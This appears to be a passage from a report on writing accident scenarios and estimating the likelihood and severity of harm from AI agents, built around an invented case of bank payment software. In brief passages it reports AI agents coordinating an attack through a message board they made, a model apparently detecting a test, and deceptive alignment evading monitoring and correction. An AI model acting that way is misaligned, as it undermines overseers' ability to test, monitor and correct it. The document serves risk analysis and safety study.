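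The history of the ozone layer shows that governments can act on gradual harm. As Chin recounts, scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners might be destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from harmful sunlight. No single refrigerator caused a disaster, and the owners were only trying to keep food cold. In 1987, governments nevertheless signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals. It helped greatly that scientists could name the chemicals and measure the ozone, because nobody has an equally clear measure of how much influence humans have over society.

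Bales responds to the objection that these scenarios are speculative by pointing to NASA, whose engineers study plausible ways a mission could fail without first proving that any of them will happen. The comparison justifies examining the scenarios but not being very confident in their details, because NASA can test parts of a spacecraft on the ground, whereas nobody can rerun a society as an experiment.

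A forecast that persuades people to act may prevent the harm it describes. Jedlička notes that a forecast can also cause the harm, as when customers who believe their bank is about to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Testing the early steps of a forecast is therefore more useful than waiting to see whether the final disaster happens.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Measures that help in several scenarios partly avoid this problem. For example, a bank that keeps enough engineers to run payments by hand would benefit during an ordinary software failure, even if AI never weakened anybody's influence over society.

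## Writing the pathway from hazard to harm

Most scenarios start as a rough idea, such as a faulty change that stops card payments, and someone has to work out how each step leads to the next. Touzet and colleagues give a checklist for the finished text, which should name the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order (including what people do), the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm.

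A practical procedure has seven steps: state the harm, draw the system's boundary, choose a method, write the steps from hazard to harm, mark each safeguard, check for gaps, and ask outsiders to challenge the result. It combines advice from several sources and is not an official standard. Later steps often reveal something missing from earlier ones, so writers should expect to revise.

### State the harm and draw the boundary

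The writer starts with the loss at the end of the pathway. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises analysts to describe a loss that matters to somebody, without naming a cause or a faulty part. "Shoppers at several banks cannot pay by card for a day" follows this rule. "The agents break the payment software" does not, because it names a cause, and an analyst who starts there will probably look only at the agents. Analysts should also record any losses they have decided to leave out.

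Analysts next decide which people and machines belong to the system. Leveson and Thomas include the parts the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind. The wind therefore stays outside the boundary, though the analysts still assume it may blow towards a city.

If the boundary is too narrow, the analysts can miss the harm. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington State installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. An analysis of the car alone would have found that the device worked, but cars on a ferry also move with their engines off. The rental cars would not start when they reached port, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

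For the bank scenario, the boundary should include the AI agents, the engineers who approve changes, the test copy of the software, the card network that sets the rules for payment messages, and the other banks that use the same model. One bank cannot control the others, but it can ask when they plan to install a change. The model's developer would draw the boundary differently, because it might be able to limit how many banks update at once but cannot hire engineers for them.

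### Five methods

Safety engineers have several established ways to get from a hazard to a harm, or back again.

| Method | Question for the analyst | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | What must fail for this harm to happen? | One known harm with several possible causes |
| Event tree | What could follow this event? | An accident whose outcome depends on the response |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | How can each part fail, and what happens then? | A finished design with well-understood parts |
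| Bow-tie diagram | What stands before and after the event? | Showing other people where the safeguards are |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Which action would be unsafe if given, missing, mistimed or wrongly prolonged? | Software, people and organisations that direct each other |

A *fault tree* has the harm at the top and its causes below, joined by AND or OR. Suppose a faulty change (F) can reach the live payment software in two ways. Either the tests miss it (T) and an engineer approves it (E), or a wrong setting (S) skips both checks. Then

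harm = F AND ((T AND E) OR S).

This gives two *minimal cut sets*, which are combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm, but would not be if any one failure were removed. The first is F, T and E, and the second is F and S. A single wrong setting (S) can therefore have the same effect as two failed safeguards (T and E), so the banks should examine that setting early, although the second combination is not necessarily the more likely one.

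An *event tree* starts with something that has already happened and traces what could follow. For example, a faulty software change might be live at several banks. The tree branches on whether engineers notice before the shops open, if not, whether they can restore the old software within an hour, and if they can't, whether shoppers can pay some other way. The outcomes range from extra work for a few engineers to patients who cannot buy medicine. The tree does not explain causes, such as how the faulty change went live, so analysts often use fault trees to find out why each safeguard might fail.

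In *FMEA*, analysts go through the parts one at a time. The test copy might contain out-of-date data and so miss a fault, or the reviewing agent might stop responding and delay an urgent repair. An extended version, FMECA, also ranks the failures, usually by severity and probability. FMEA is a good way to avoid forgetting a part, but it does little to show what happens when two parts interact in odd ways.

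A *bow-tie diagram* puts the event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left, an event tree of its consequences on the right, and the safeguards marked along the lines. The banks might find that they have drawn three safeguards on the left (tests, a second agent's review and an engineer's approval) and only one on the right (restoring the old software), an imbalance that is easy to overlook in a written list. But any cause or consequence missing from the trees will also be missing from the diagram.

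### Harm from parts that all work

In most of these methods, the analyst looks for something that has failed. Leveson and Thomas explain that studying parts separately is reliable only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system, there are no feedback loops, and it is enough to examine interactions two at a time. Software-heavy systems often don't meet these conditions.

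One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to switch off its engines as soon as it touched down. Sensors on its legs were meant to signal the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The engineers also started the software early to spread the load on the processor. By the handbook's account, the sensors and the software both worked as their designers expected, but the software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

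A slide from INCOSE, the systems engineers' association, makes the same distinction between reliability and safety. It matches FMEA with parts that are unreliable but safe, and STPA with systems that are reliable but unsafe.

An analyst using STPA draws a diagram of who directs whom, with the commands each person or program can give and the feedback each receives. The analyst then takes every command and asks whether harm could follow in any of four ways:

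- nobody gives the command when the situation requires it;
- somebody gives it when it is unsafe;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

For each unsafe case, the analyst works out why it might happen. The person or program giving the command may have a wrong picture of the situation, perhaps because the feedback is late, false or missing. A correct command can also get lost on the way or have no effect.

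Google has used STPA on ordinary software. Its reliability engineers describe a 2021 outage in an article for the computing association USENIX. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a wrong figure for one critical service and calculated correctly from that figure, which produced a quota that was far too small. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

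The engineers had paid close attention to how the program adjusted quotas and much less to how it learned what each service was using. They now look for "hazard states", in which the system could cause harm but hasn't yet. Google's system was in such a state for weeks, long enough for the engineers to have fixed the problem if they had been looking for it.

There is some evidence that STPA is practical. According to the Google engineers, each analysis took only weeks of engineering time, and together they uncovered hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) mentions that STPA and a related method for investigating accidents have been used on dozens of Google's critical internal systems.

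Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and the handbook does not give details of the comparisons. Google does not report how many of its scenarios a good fault tree would also have found. There is a convincing case for using STPA on interactions, but not for abandoning the other methods. Chin recommends traditional techniques where one step leads directly to the next, and STPA where feedback and cascades matter.

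All five methods are harder to apply to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot usefully divide a modern AI model in this way. STPA partly avoids the problem because the analyst can treat the model as a single decision-maker and study its commands and feedback. But an AI system may find routes its designers did not plan, which a diagram of the intended commands would leave out. OpenAI's agents, for example, coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through a message board they had made for themselves. Analysts should therefore include in the diagram everything an agent *can* reach, as well as everything it is supposed to use.

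### The payments scenario, step by step

This invented scenario describes an update to payment software that goes wrong. A card network announces that, from 1 March, every payment message must include an extra security code. Older shop terminals cannot send the code, so the network exempts them until the end of the year. If everything goes to plan, AI agents at each bank update the software, an engineer approves the change, and customers notice nothing.

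1. **Shared model.** Twelve banks use agents built on the same model to maintain their payment software.
2. **Faulty change.** The agents all overlook the exemption. They write software that rejects any payment without the code.
3. **Tests that miss it.** The agents also write the tests, and every test payment includes the code. The change passes, and the engineers approve it.
4. **Simultaneous rollout.** All the banks install the change on the night before the deadline. Each bank's agents first apply it to 5% of payments. After an hour without unusual rejections, they extend it to the rest.
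5. **Stopped payments.** The shops open in the morning, and the software rejects every payment from an older terminal.
6. **Slow recovery.** Engineers see that other banks are in trouble too and blame the card network. When they find the real cause, they cannot simply restore the old software, because it does not send the code that the network now requires. They need until the next day to write and test a correct version.

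An analyst using a fault tree would arrive at step 3. The harm requires a faulty change to pass the tests, so the analyst asks how the tests could miss the fault. One possible reason is that they include no payments from older terminals. The remedy is to add such payments, preferably recorded from real shops.

Step 4 is harder to find this way because the rollout check did not fail. The agents counted the rejected payments correctly and followed a sensible rule. But at two in the morning nearly all payments come from online shops, which send the code, so the count gave no information about the terminals that would be in use six hours later.

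An analyst using STPA would examine the command "extend the change to all payments" whether or not anything had failed.

| How the command could be unsafe | What might happen at the banks |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agents do not extend the change by the deadline, and the network rejects payments without the code |
| Given when unsafe | The agents extend a change that rejects older terminals |
| Mistimed | The agents extend it before any older terminal has sent a payment through the new software |
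| Stopped too soon | The agents stop halfway, and the bank's computers follow two different rules |

The "mistimed" row describes the problem in step 4. An analyst who had already thought of this problem could add it to a fault tree, but asking "what failed?" would not have brought it to mind. The remedy is also different. The agents should wait until enough payments from every kind of terminal have gone through, however many hours that takes. The "missing" row shows that the banks cannot make themselves safe by blocking every change, because making no changes would also stop payments.

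The same four questions help with slow recovery. At a Google workshop whose slides USENIX (2025) published, participants warmed up by listing reasons why a service would *not* be rolled back (returned to its previous version). A scenario that ends at "payments stop" would leave out two possibilities at the banks: the engineers might not order a rollback because they suspect the network is at fault, or they might order one and find that the old version no longer works.

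### Mark each safeguard

For every safeguard in the pathway, the writer should record what it depends on and how it could fail in this particular case.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Why it does not stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Test payments that resemble real ones | The agents wrote the tests with the same misunderstanding |
| Engineer's approval | Someone reading more than the test results | The tests passed, so the engineers approve |
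| Gradual rollout | Early payments that resemble later ones | Older terminals send almost nothing at night |
| Restoring the old software | An old version that still works | The network has changed its rules |

Leveson and Thomas do not allow analysts to drop an unsafe action from the list because a safeguard exists. In the worst case the safeguard may not work, and the designers would want to prevent the action anyway. The disadvantage is that the list is long and doesn't separate remote dangers from likely ones, so somebody still has to estimate which ones matter most.

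The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen when a company relies on safeguards that share a blind spot. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new detection feature was defined as having 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. In tests and in the first several updates in real use, the rule for the last input accepted any value, so the software never had to look for it. A separate program checked updates on the false assumption that all 21 inputs would be there. On 19 July, an update required a specific value for the last input, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing input.

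CrowdStrike had based the release on its earlier tests, its trust in the checking program and the success of previous updates, according to a company statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. None of these three reasons for confidence involved a real attempt to read the missing input. CrowdStrike also didn't release the update in stages. It has since introduced staged releases, added tests for every input and hired two outside firms to review the code.

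### Check for gaps

A well-written scenario can seem more likely than it is. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate the probability of events that come to mind easily, such as a recent, widely reported failure. Added detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, though it can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. "A faulty change stops card payments" covers more possibilities than "a faulty change stops card payments on the Saturday before Christmas, while the chief engineer is on a plane". A writer can test each detail by deleting it. If the next step still follows, the detail should probably go. The exemption for older terminals has to stay, because the fault would not occur without it.

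Another common problem is leaving out the steps between the hazard and the harm. "The model makes a mistake, and the country's payments stop" does not explain why nobody caught the mistake or why so many banks failed together. Those missing steps are where a safeguard could go.

Leveson and Thomas show how to fill such a gap using the example of automatic aircraft brakes. In their unfinished scenario, the brakes do not engage after landing because the system received no signal that the aircraft is on the ground. They insist that the analyst explain why the signal is missing. One possible reason is that the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and not turning fast enough. This explanation is more useful to engineers than "no signal" because they can do something about a sensor that is unreliable on wet runways.

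They also warn against listing single causes, such as "loss of power" or "delayed feedback", instead of writing out a scenario. Such a list hides how the causes combine, though it may look thorough, and the analysis becomes little more than an FMEA.

A set of scenarios can also be too close to past incidents. After its outage, CrowdStrike reported that the same scenario could no longer occur. That is probably true, but a list of only repaired faults would give little warning of the next one. The Google engineers acknowledge a similar weakness in learning from outages, since a company that prevents failures has fewer to learn from. Past incidents are still a good place to start, provided the writer asks what else the same weakness could cause. CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault because they did not resemble real use. At a hospital, engineers might similarly test a medical assistant only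 on complete patient records, although doctors often have to work with incomplete ones.

### Ask outsiders to find another path

People who have spent weeks on a scenario are poor judges of what it leaves out. Useful outside reviewers for the bank scenario would include somebody from the card network, an engineer from a bank that does not use the model, and a shopkeeper with an old terminal, who might spot the fault in step 2 faster than an AI specialist would.

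Companies often write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Touzet and colleagues cite Leveson's criticism that people who write such arguments tend to focus on supporting evidence. Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. The banks should therefore ask outsiders to find a path to the harm that is missing from the list, not merely to review the document.

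Outsiders also need to see which possibilities the writers discarded. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published an unusually open account of how it built scenarios about the future of advanced AI. The scenarios are for policymakers and much broader than a hazard analysis, but the procedure is relevant. The team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research. These have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, and asked outside experts to look for blind spots.

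One discarded combination was a future with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. The team left it out because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it did not think this future unlikely. The remaining scenarios would therefore not cover a serious accident with such a model in that future. The team published its reasons, so readers can notice this gap and object to it.

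### When the set is complete enough

Some practical tests can help a team judge whether it has written enough scenarios, since no fixed number is enough. Each harm on the list should have at least one full pathway, and each safeguard should fail in at least one scenario. Each important command should have an answer to all four STPA questions, even if the answer is "not applicable" with a reason. The team can probably stop when new scenarios no longer require any new safeguard.

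The banks could also have two teams work separately and then compare their lists, using much the same method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 pathways, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all pathways, there are about 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total. Together the teams found 23 different pathways, so about two are missing. This estimate will probably be too low, because some pathways are hard to see and both teams will tend to miss them.

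In a harder test, an organiser picks a real accident, describes the system as it was beforehand to analysts who have not heard about the accident, and checks whether they find the cause. Leveson and Thomas report that in some trials of this kind, only the analysts using STPA found it. Passing the test shows that analysts can find one hidden pathway, but gives little indication of how many others they would miss.

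None of these tests can prove that a set is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe command "provably complete", but if the analyst leaves the card network out of the diagram, nobody will ask the four questions about its commands. Proving that nothing was missing would require a full description of the system and everything that could affect it, and that description could be checked only against what people already know. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can give complete guarantees about AI. They recommend writing down the assumptions behind an assessment, since one false assumption can invalidate all of it.

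Even a set of scenarios that is complete today might be incomplete next month. The banks should date their scenarios and decide in advance which changes would prompt a review, such as a new version of the model, a new permission for the agents, a change in the network's rules or several more banks adopting the same model.

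## Estimating likelihood and severity when there is no attacker

Once the banks have a set of scenarios, they need to estimate roughly how often each would happen and how much damage it would do, so they can decide which to deal with first. Accidents are easier to estimate than attacks in one respect, since nobody has to guess what an attacker wants. But serious accidents are rare, and some kinds have never happened, so there are few or no past cases to count.

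### The accident formula

A first estimate needs four quantities:

expected harm per year = exposures × chance of an error × chance that safeguards miss it × harm per accident

An *exposure* is one occasion when the error could happen, such as a software change or a question to a medical assistant. Multiplying the first three quantities gives the expected number of accidents per year.

The figures below are invented. The last row is an extra step, because an outage at several banks does much more harm than an outage at one.

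| Step | Assumed figure | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| The agents make changes | 2 million a year | 2,000,000 |
| A change would stop payments | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| The checks miss it | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| It hits several banks | 1 in 10 | 0.04 |

On these figures, payments stop somewhere every two and a half years on average, and an outage affects several banks once every 25 years on average. An outage at several banks could still happen much sooner, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 33%.

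The harm also varies from one outage to the next. Suppose four in five of the larger outages end within a day and cost €100 million each, while one in five lasts a week and costs €2 billion. The average cost is €480 million, so the expected harm is about €19 million a year. More than 80% of this comes from the week-long outages, which happen only once in 125 years on average. An estimate based only on the typical outage would leave out most of the expected harm. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this by letting assessors give one scenario several levels of severity, each with its own likelihood.

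People make mistakes too, so the banks should compare the result with a baseline. If engineers working without the agents would cause a large outage once in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, only half of the 0.04 is extra risk from the agents.

### Which input matters most

Doubling any input doubles the result, so in practice the most important input is the one the banks know least about. The next table changes one input at a time, again with invented ranges.

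| Input | Lowest and highest plausible figure | Outages at several banks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a year | 1.5 million to 3 million | Once in 33 years to once in 17 |
| Errors | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 30,000 | Once in 75 years to once in 7.5 |
| Errors the checks miss | 1 in 200 to 1 in 5 | Once in 100 years to once in 2.5 |
| Outages that hit several banks | 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 | Once in 50 years to once in 5 |

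The banks can count the changes, so that input adds little uncertainty. The checks add the most, and money spent on testing them would improve the estimate more than money spent on anything else in the table. The banks can expect anything from one large outage in 800 years, if all four inputs are at their best, to ten a year, if all four are at their worst.

Multiplying can also mislead if the banks measure each input separately. Suppose 2 of the 20 errors a year would hit several banks because all the agents share a misunderstanding. If the checks share it too, they might miss 1 in 10 of these errors, but only 1 in 90 of the other 18. The checks still miss 1 in 50 overall, but large outages happen once in 5 years instead of the once in 25 that multiplying predicts.

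Each figure should therefore be a *conditional* probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The banks need to know how often the checks miss an error that would hit several banks. Wisakanto and colleagues break scenarios down this way. Their worked example, a misuse case, multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that somebody misuses it and the chance that harm follows. In an accident, the middle step becomes an error that the safeguards miss.

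### Incident records and near misses

Incident databases are an obvious but incomplete source of error rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, points out that participation in repositories such as the AI Incident Database is not mandatory. Nobody knows how many incidents are missing. Some victims never find out, like the two organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems.

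The databases also don't count exposures, such as how many times a system was used. Suppose one medical assistant has 40 reported errors and another has 4. If doctors used the first 10 million times and the second 100,000 times, the first has the lower reported error rate, at 1 in 250,000 compared with 1 in 25,000. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers disclose little about where and how people use their models, and that researchers often have to reconstruct usage from surveys and voluntary reports. Anthropic's review of its security tests was more useful in this respect because it covered all 141,006 runs, including those where nothing went wrong.

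Near misses are more common than accidents. In the payments example, the checks catch nearly 20 dangerous changes a year, so the banks can estimate the error rate within a year or two without waiting for outages. But a near miss is recorded only if somebody recognises it. If every check relies on the same mistaken assumption as the agents, the dangerous change passes them all and no near miss is recorded.

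A rising count of near misses is also ambiguous. The agents may be making more errors, the checks may have improved, or engineers may have become more willing to report. If a bank punishes people for near misses, they will probably soon report very few.

### What a clean test allows us to claim

Evaluators can also test the agents on many changes and count the errors. If errors are rare, the count will often be zero, but that does not show that the true rate is zero.

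If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if we see no errors in n trials, we can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

A test of 10,000 changes with no dangerous errors supports only an error rate below 3 in 10,000. At 2 million changes a year, the agents could still make as many as 600 dangerous errors instead of the assumed 20. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to make 300,000 changes without a dangerous error. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass that test only one time in 20.

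The same rule applies to years of operation. Ten years without a large outage would support only a rate below 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. The banks would need 75 years without one to support "less than once in 25 years", and by then they would have replaced the model many times. Aviation requirements can be as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such a failure to support by experience alone. Aircraft engineers can instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts, which AI developers cannot do.

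Evaluators can save time by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose nearly all the dangerous errors occur in changes made in response to new card network rules, and only 1 change in 100 is of this kind. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 then means about 1 in 1,000 among the difficult changes, so 3,000 trials of those changes without a dangerous error would be enough. This works only if the evaluators are right about which changes are difficult.

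The rule also requires independent trials that resemble real use. Ten thousand slight variations on one change are closer to a single trial. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most assessments examine isolated models, and realistic assessments are often slow and expensive. A model may also detect the test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's simulation. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. More trials do not solve this problem, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it detects a test.

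### Expert judgement

Where there are no records or realistic tests, estimates have to be informed guesses. Touzet and colleagues recommend making them with structured methods such as the Delphi technique. Experts give their estimates anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary with the reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate.

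In the version used by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors first work independently, then compare their assumptions if their answers differ widely, though they don't have to agree. The final figure is the highest one with a good justification, so the method leans towards overestimating the risk by design.

Experts can also practise on questions with known answers. If a well-calibrated expert gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen. But good calibration on ordinary events is weak evidence of good calibration on events that happen once a century. Agreement among experts can also mislead, particularly if they have all read the same few papers.

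The banks can combine judgement with data using Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. Suppose the experts think the error rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the agents then make 20,000 changes without an error. The chance of an error-free run that long is 82% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one, so the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 86%. Under the 3/n rule, the banks could not yet rule out the higher rate. The Bayesian method makes fuller use of the evidence, but its result depends on the probabilities the experts started with. If they left the true rate out of the possibilities they considered, the method cannot find it, however much data the banks collect.

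### Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each one at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They have to consider harm from a system that performs badly as well as one that performs well, so the assessment includes accidents from the start.

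The assessors then assign each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom band covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands are wide because nobody knows enough to give an exact probability for something that has never happened.

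A large payment outage has about a 4% chance in a given year, which puts it below the top band. With the worst figure for the checks, the chance is 33%, which puts it in the top band. The uncertainty about the checks therefore remains, and it is large enough to change the outage's band.

When several scenarios concern the same part of the system, the method keeps the highest risk level instead of averaging them. This is sensible, since nine trivial scenarios should not make a catastrophic one look moderate. The disadvantage is that the result doesn't reflect how risks accumulate. Ten independent scenarios with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one will happen, but the highest level is the same as for one such scenario. The method also produces a table that counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the accumulated risk there. Ziosi and colleagues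 describe the same gap in companies' safety frameworks, which tend to accept or reject risks one at a time.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad coverage over depth, and they describe the aim as "a mediocre answer to the right question". That seems reasonable for deciding which scenarios need more work, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a particular risk is low enough to accept. The first user tests used an early version of their spreadsheet, and expert reviewers suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they begin.

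### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A June 2026 preprint gives a much more precise estimate, a 12.8% probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The calculation uses a bow-tie diagram with six threats on the left. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. For example, the starting probability of deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, is 20%. The three barriers against it are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that work on very capable systems. They fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, which gives

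0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

The six threats add up to about 12.4%, close to the published figure. Malicious misuse, one of the six, contributes about 2.5 percentage points, so the same inputs give about 10% without an attacker.

The interval comes from a *Monte Carlo simulation*. The researchers gave each of the 23 probabilities a range, and a computer picked a random value from each range, calculated the total and repeated this 1,000 times. In 90% of the repetitions, the total was between 11.3% and 14.4%.

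This interval is narrow mainly because the computer picked each value independently, so high and low values largely cancelled out. Similarly, a single die can land on anything from 1 to 6, but the average of 23 dice is usually between 3 and 4. The values stop cancelling out if something pushes them all in the same direction. For example, an analyst who is too optimistic about one safeguard is probably too optimistic about the others.

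The preprint's own input ranges allow a much wider range of totals, from about 4% with every input at its lowest value to about 30% with every input at its highest. When the researchers moved only the six starting probabilities together, the total ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the 90% interval.

The barriers are not independent either. The same alignment techniques guard against three of the threats, and the same limits on computing power guard against three. If one of these barriers fails, it fails for all three threats. The researchers acknowledge that related failures could make the risk higher than they estimated.

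The ranges are based on little evidence. For instance, the preprint gives a 50–70% chance that isolating an AI system will fail. The researchers inferred this partly from informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. They acknowledge repeatedly in their notes that no source states the range they used. Running the simulation a million times would smooth the interval but add no knowledge about AI. One of the expert estimates that the preprint cites for comparison is 10–80%, which probably better reflects how much anyone knows.

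The preprint's severity score does not support the conclusion that a loss of control would usually be mild. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would limit most of the damage. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, the same inputs add up to about 14, which is off the scale.

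The researchers published all their inputs, so other people can check the arithmetic and try different assumptions. This is an advantage over an estimate for which an expert gives only a percentage.

### When to use something other than a number

Touzet and colleagues describe six levels of detail, based on work by Paté-Cornell in 1996. At the lowest level, the analyst only identifies the hazard. The next three levels add a worst case, a plausible upper limit and a single best estimate. The fifth adds a curve showing the probability of each amount of damage, like Kaplan and Garrick's, and the sixth a set of curves showing how far the experts disagree. Touzet and colleagues favour the higher levels for important decisions about AI. But the evidence should decide the level, and the loss-of-control preprint used methods from a high level with evidence that probably supports only a low one.

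The banks can use a single figure when they have counted both errors and exposures, as they can for ordinary faulty changes. For a large outage, a range better reflects the uncertainty. The banks then need a safety margin between their estimate and the most risk they will accept. If they can accept one large outage in 25 years, and their estimate could be ten times too low, they should aim for an estimate of one in 250 years. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin for such uncertainties, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out.

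Ordered categories suit harms that people can rank but not count. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples of harms that are hard to estimate clearly. The Code accepts descriptions such as "unlikely" and "high impact". These need written definitions, because one person may use "unlikely" to mean a 1 in 10 chance and another a 1 in 1,000 chance. Even then, assessors should not multiply the categories as if they were measurements.

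Sometimes a flat prohibition is better than any estimate. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. The banks could make a fixed rule of the limit suggested earlier, updating only one bank a day. An inspector can check this rule without knowing how often the agents make mistakes, but it would also delay an urgent repair that every bank needs. A prohibition is easiest to justify when the harm would be irreversible, the estimates differ by factors of hundreds, and people can verify that everyone obeys. It is much harder to guarantee what a model itself will do, because developers cannot fully explain how it works.

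Accumulating harms fit the accident formula worst, because there may be no separate accidents to count. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The harm may depend on the whole series of messages, so a test that treats each message as a separate exposure and scores one reply at a time can miss it.

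Gradual harm can also change the other inputs. As the banks lose engineers who understand payment software, the share of dangerous errors that the checks miss might rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5. Large outages would then happen once every 2.5 years instead of once every 25, even though the agents haven't got worse.

For harms like this, the banks should measure the trend and set a limit in advance. They might require every bank to keep at least eight engineers who can run payments by hand, and test them once a year. If a bank fell below eight, it would have to train or hire someone before giving the agents any more work. Eight is a judgement, but the banks can count engineers this year, while they might have to wait decades for enough outages to check a probability.

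## Comparing the results with misuse-focused analyses

The banks have one budget for protecting payments from both accidents and attacks, so they need to compare the two risks. They can do this only if both estimates measure the same outcome over the same period and exclude harm that would have happened without AI. Analysts who study misuse have their own methods for estimating how much harm AI adds.

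### Building a misuse analysis

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual approach in its voluntary guidelines for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The latest version appears to be the second public draft (2025). People could use "dual-use" models for serious harm as well as for good. More than 70 experts commented on the first version, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the second draft.

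Under the guidelines, developers should write *threat profiles* before they train a model. A profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that would follow. Since the model does not exist yet, the developer estimates its abilities from similar models already in use.

In the bank scenario, the actor might be a criminal group that wants a ransom. The group has to steal engineers' passwords, get into the payment software of several banks, install a change that blocks payments, and collect the money without being caught. A model could help it write convincing emails and find weaknesses in the software, but might not help much with collecting the ransom. NIST points out that models often help with only some of the tasks in such a chain.

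The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate should focus on the *marginal risk*, which is the risk the model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. If an older model writes equally convincing emails, the new one adds no risk at that step. The developer should also allow for barriers outside the model. For example, a terrorist with perfect instructions for growing a pathogen still needs a laboratory and materials.

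A footnote in the guidelines excludes accidental harm to public safety. This leaves an odd gap, because the guidelines define dual-use models to include those that could evade human control through deception. A developer who followed only these guidelines would consider the risk of a criminal using such a model, but not the risk of the model evading control on its own.

### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks

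SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to quantify this kind of analysis. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Their method has six steps: choose the scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose measures of AI capability, estimate how much risk AI adds, and combine the results.

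Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

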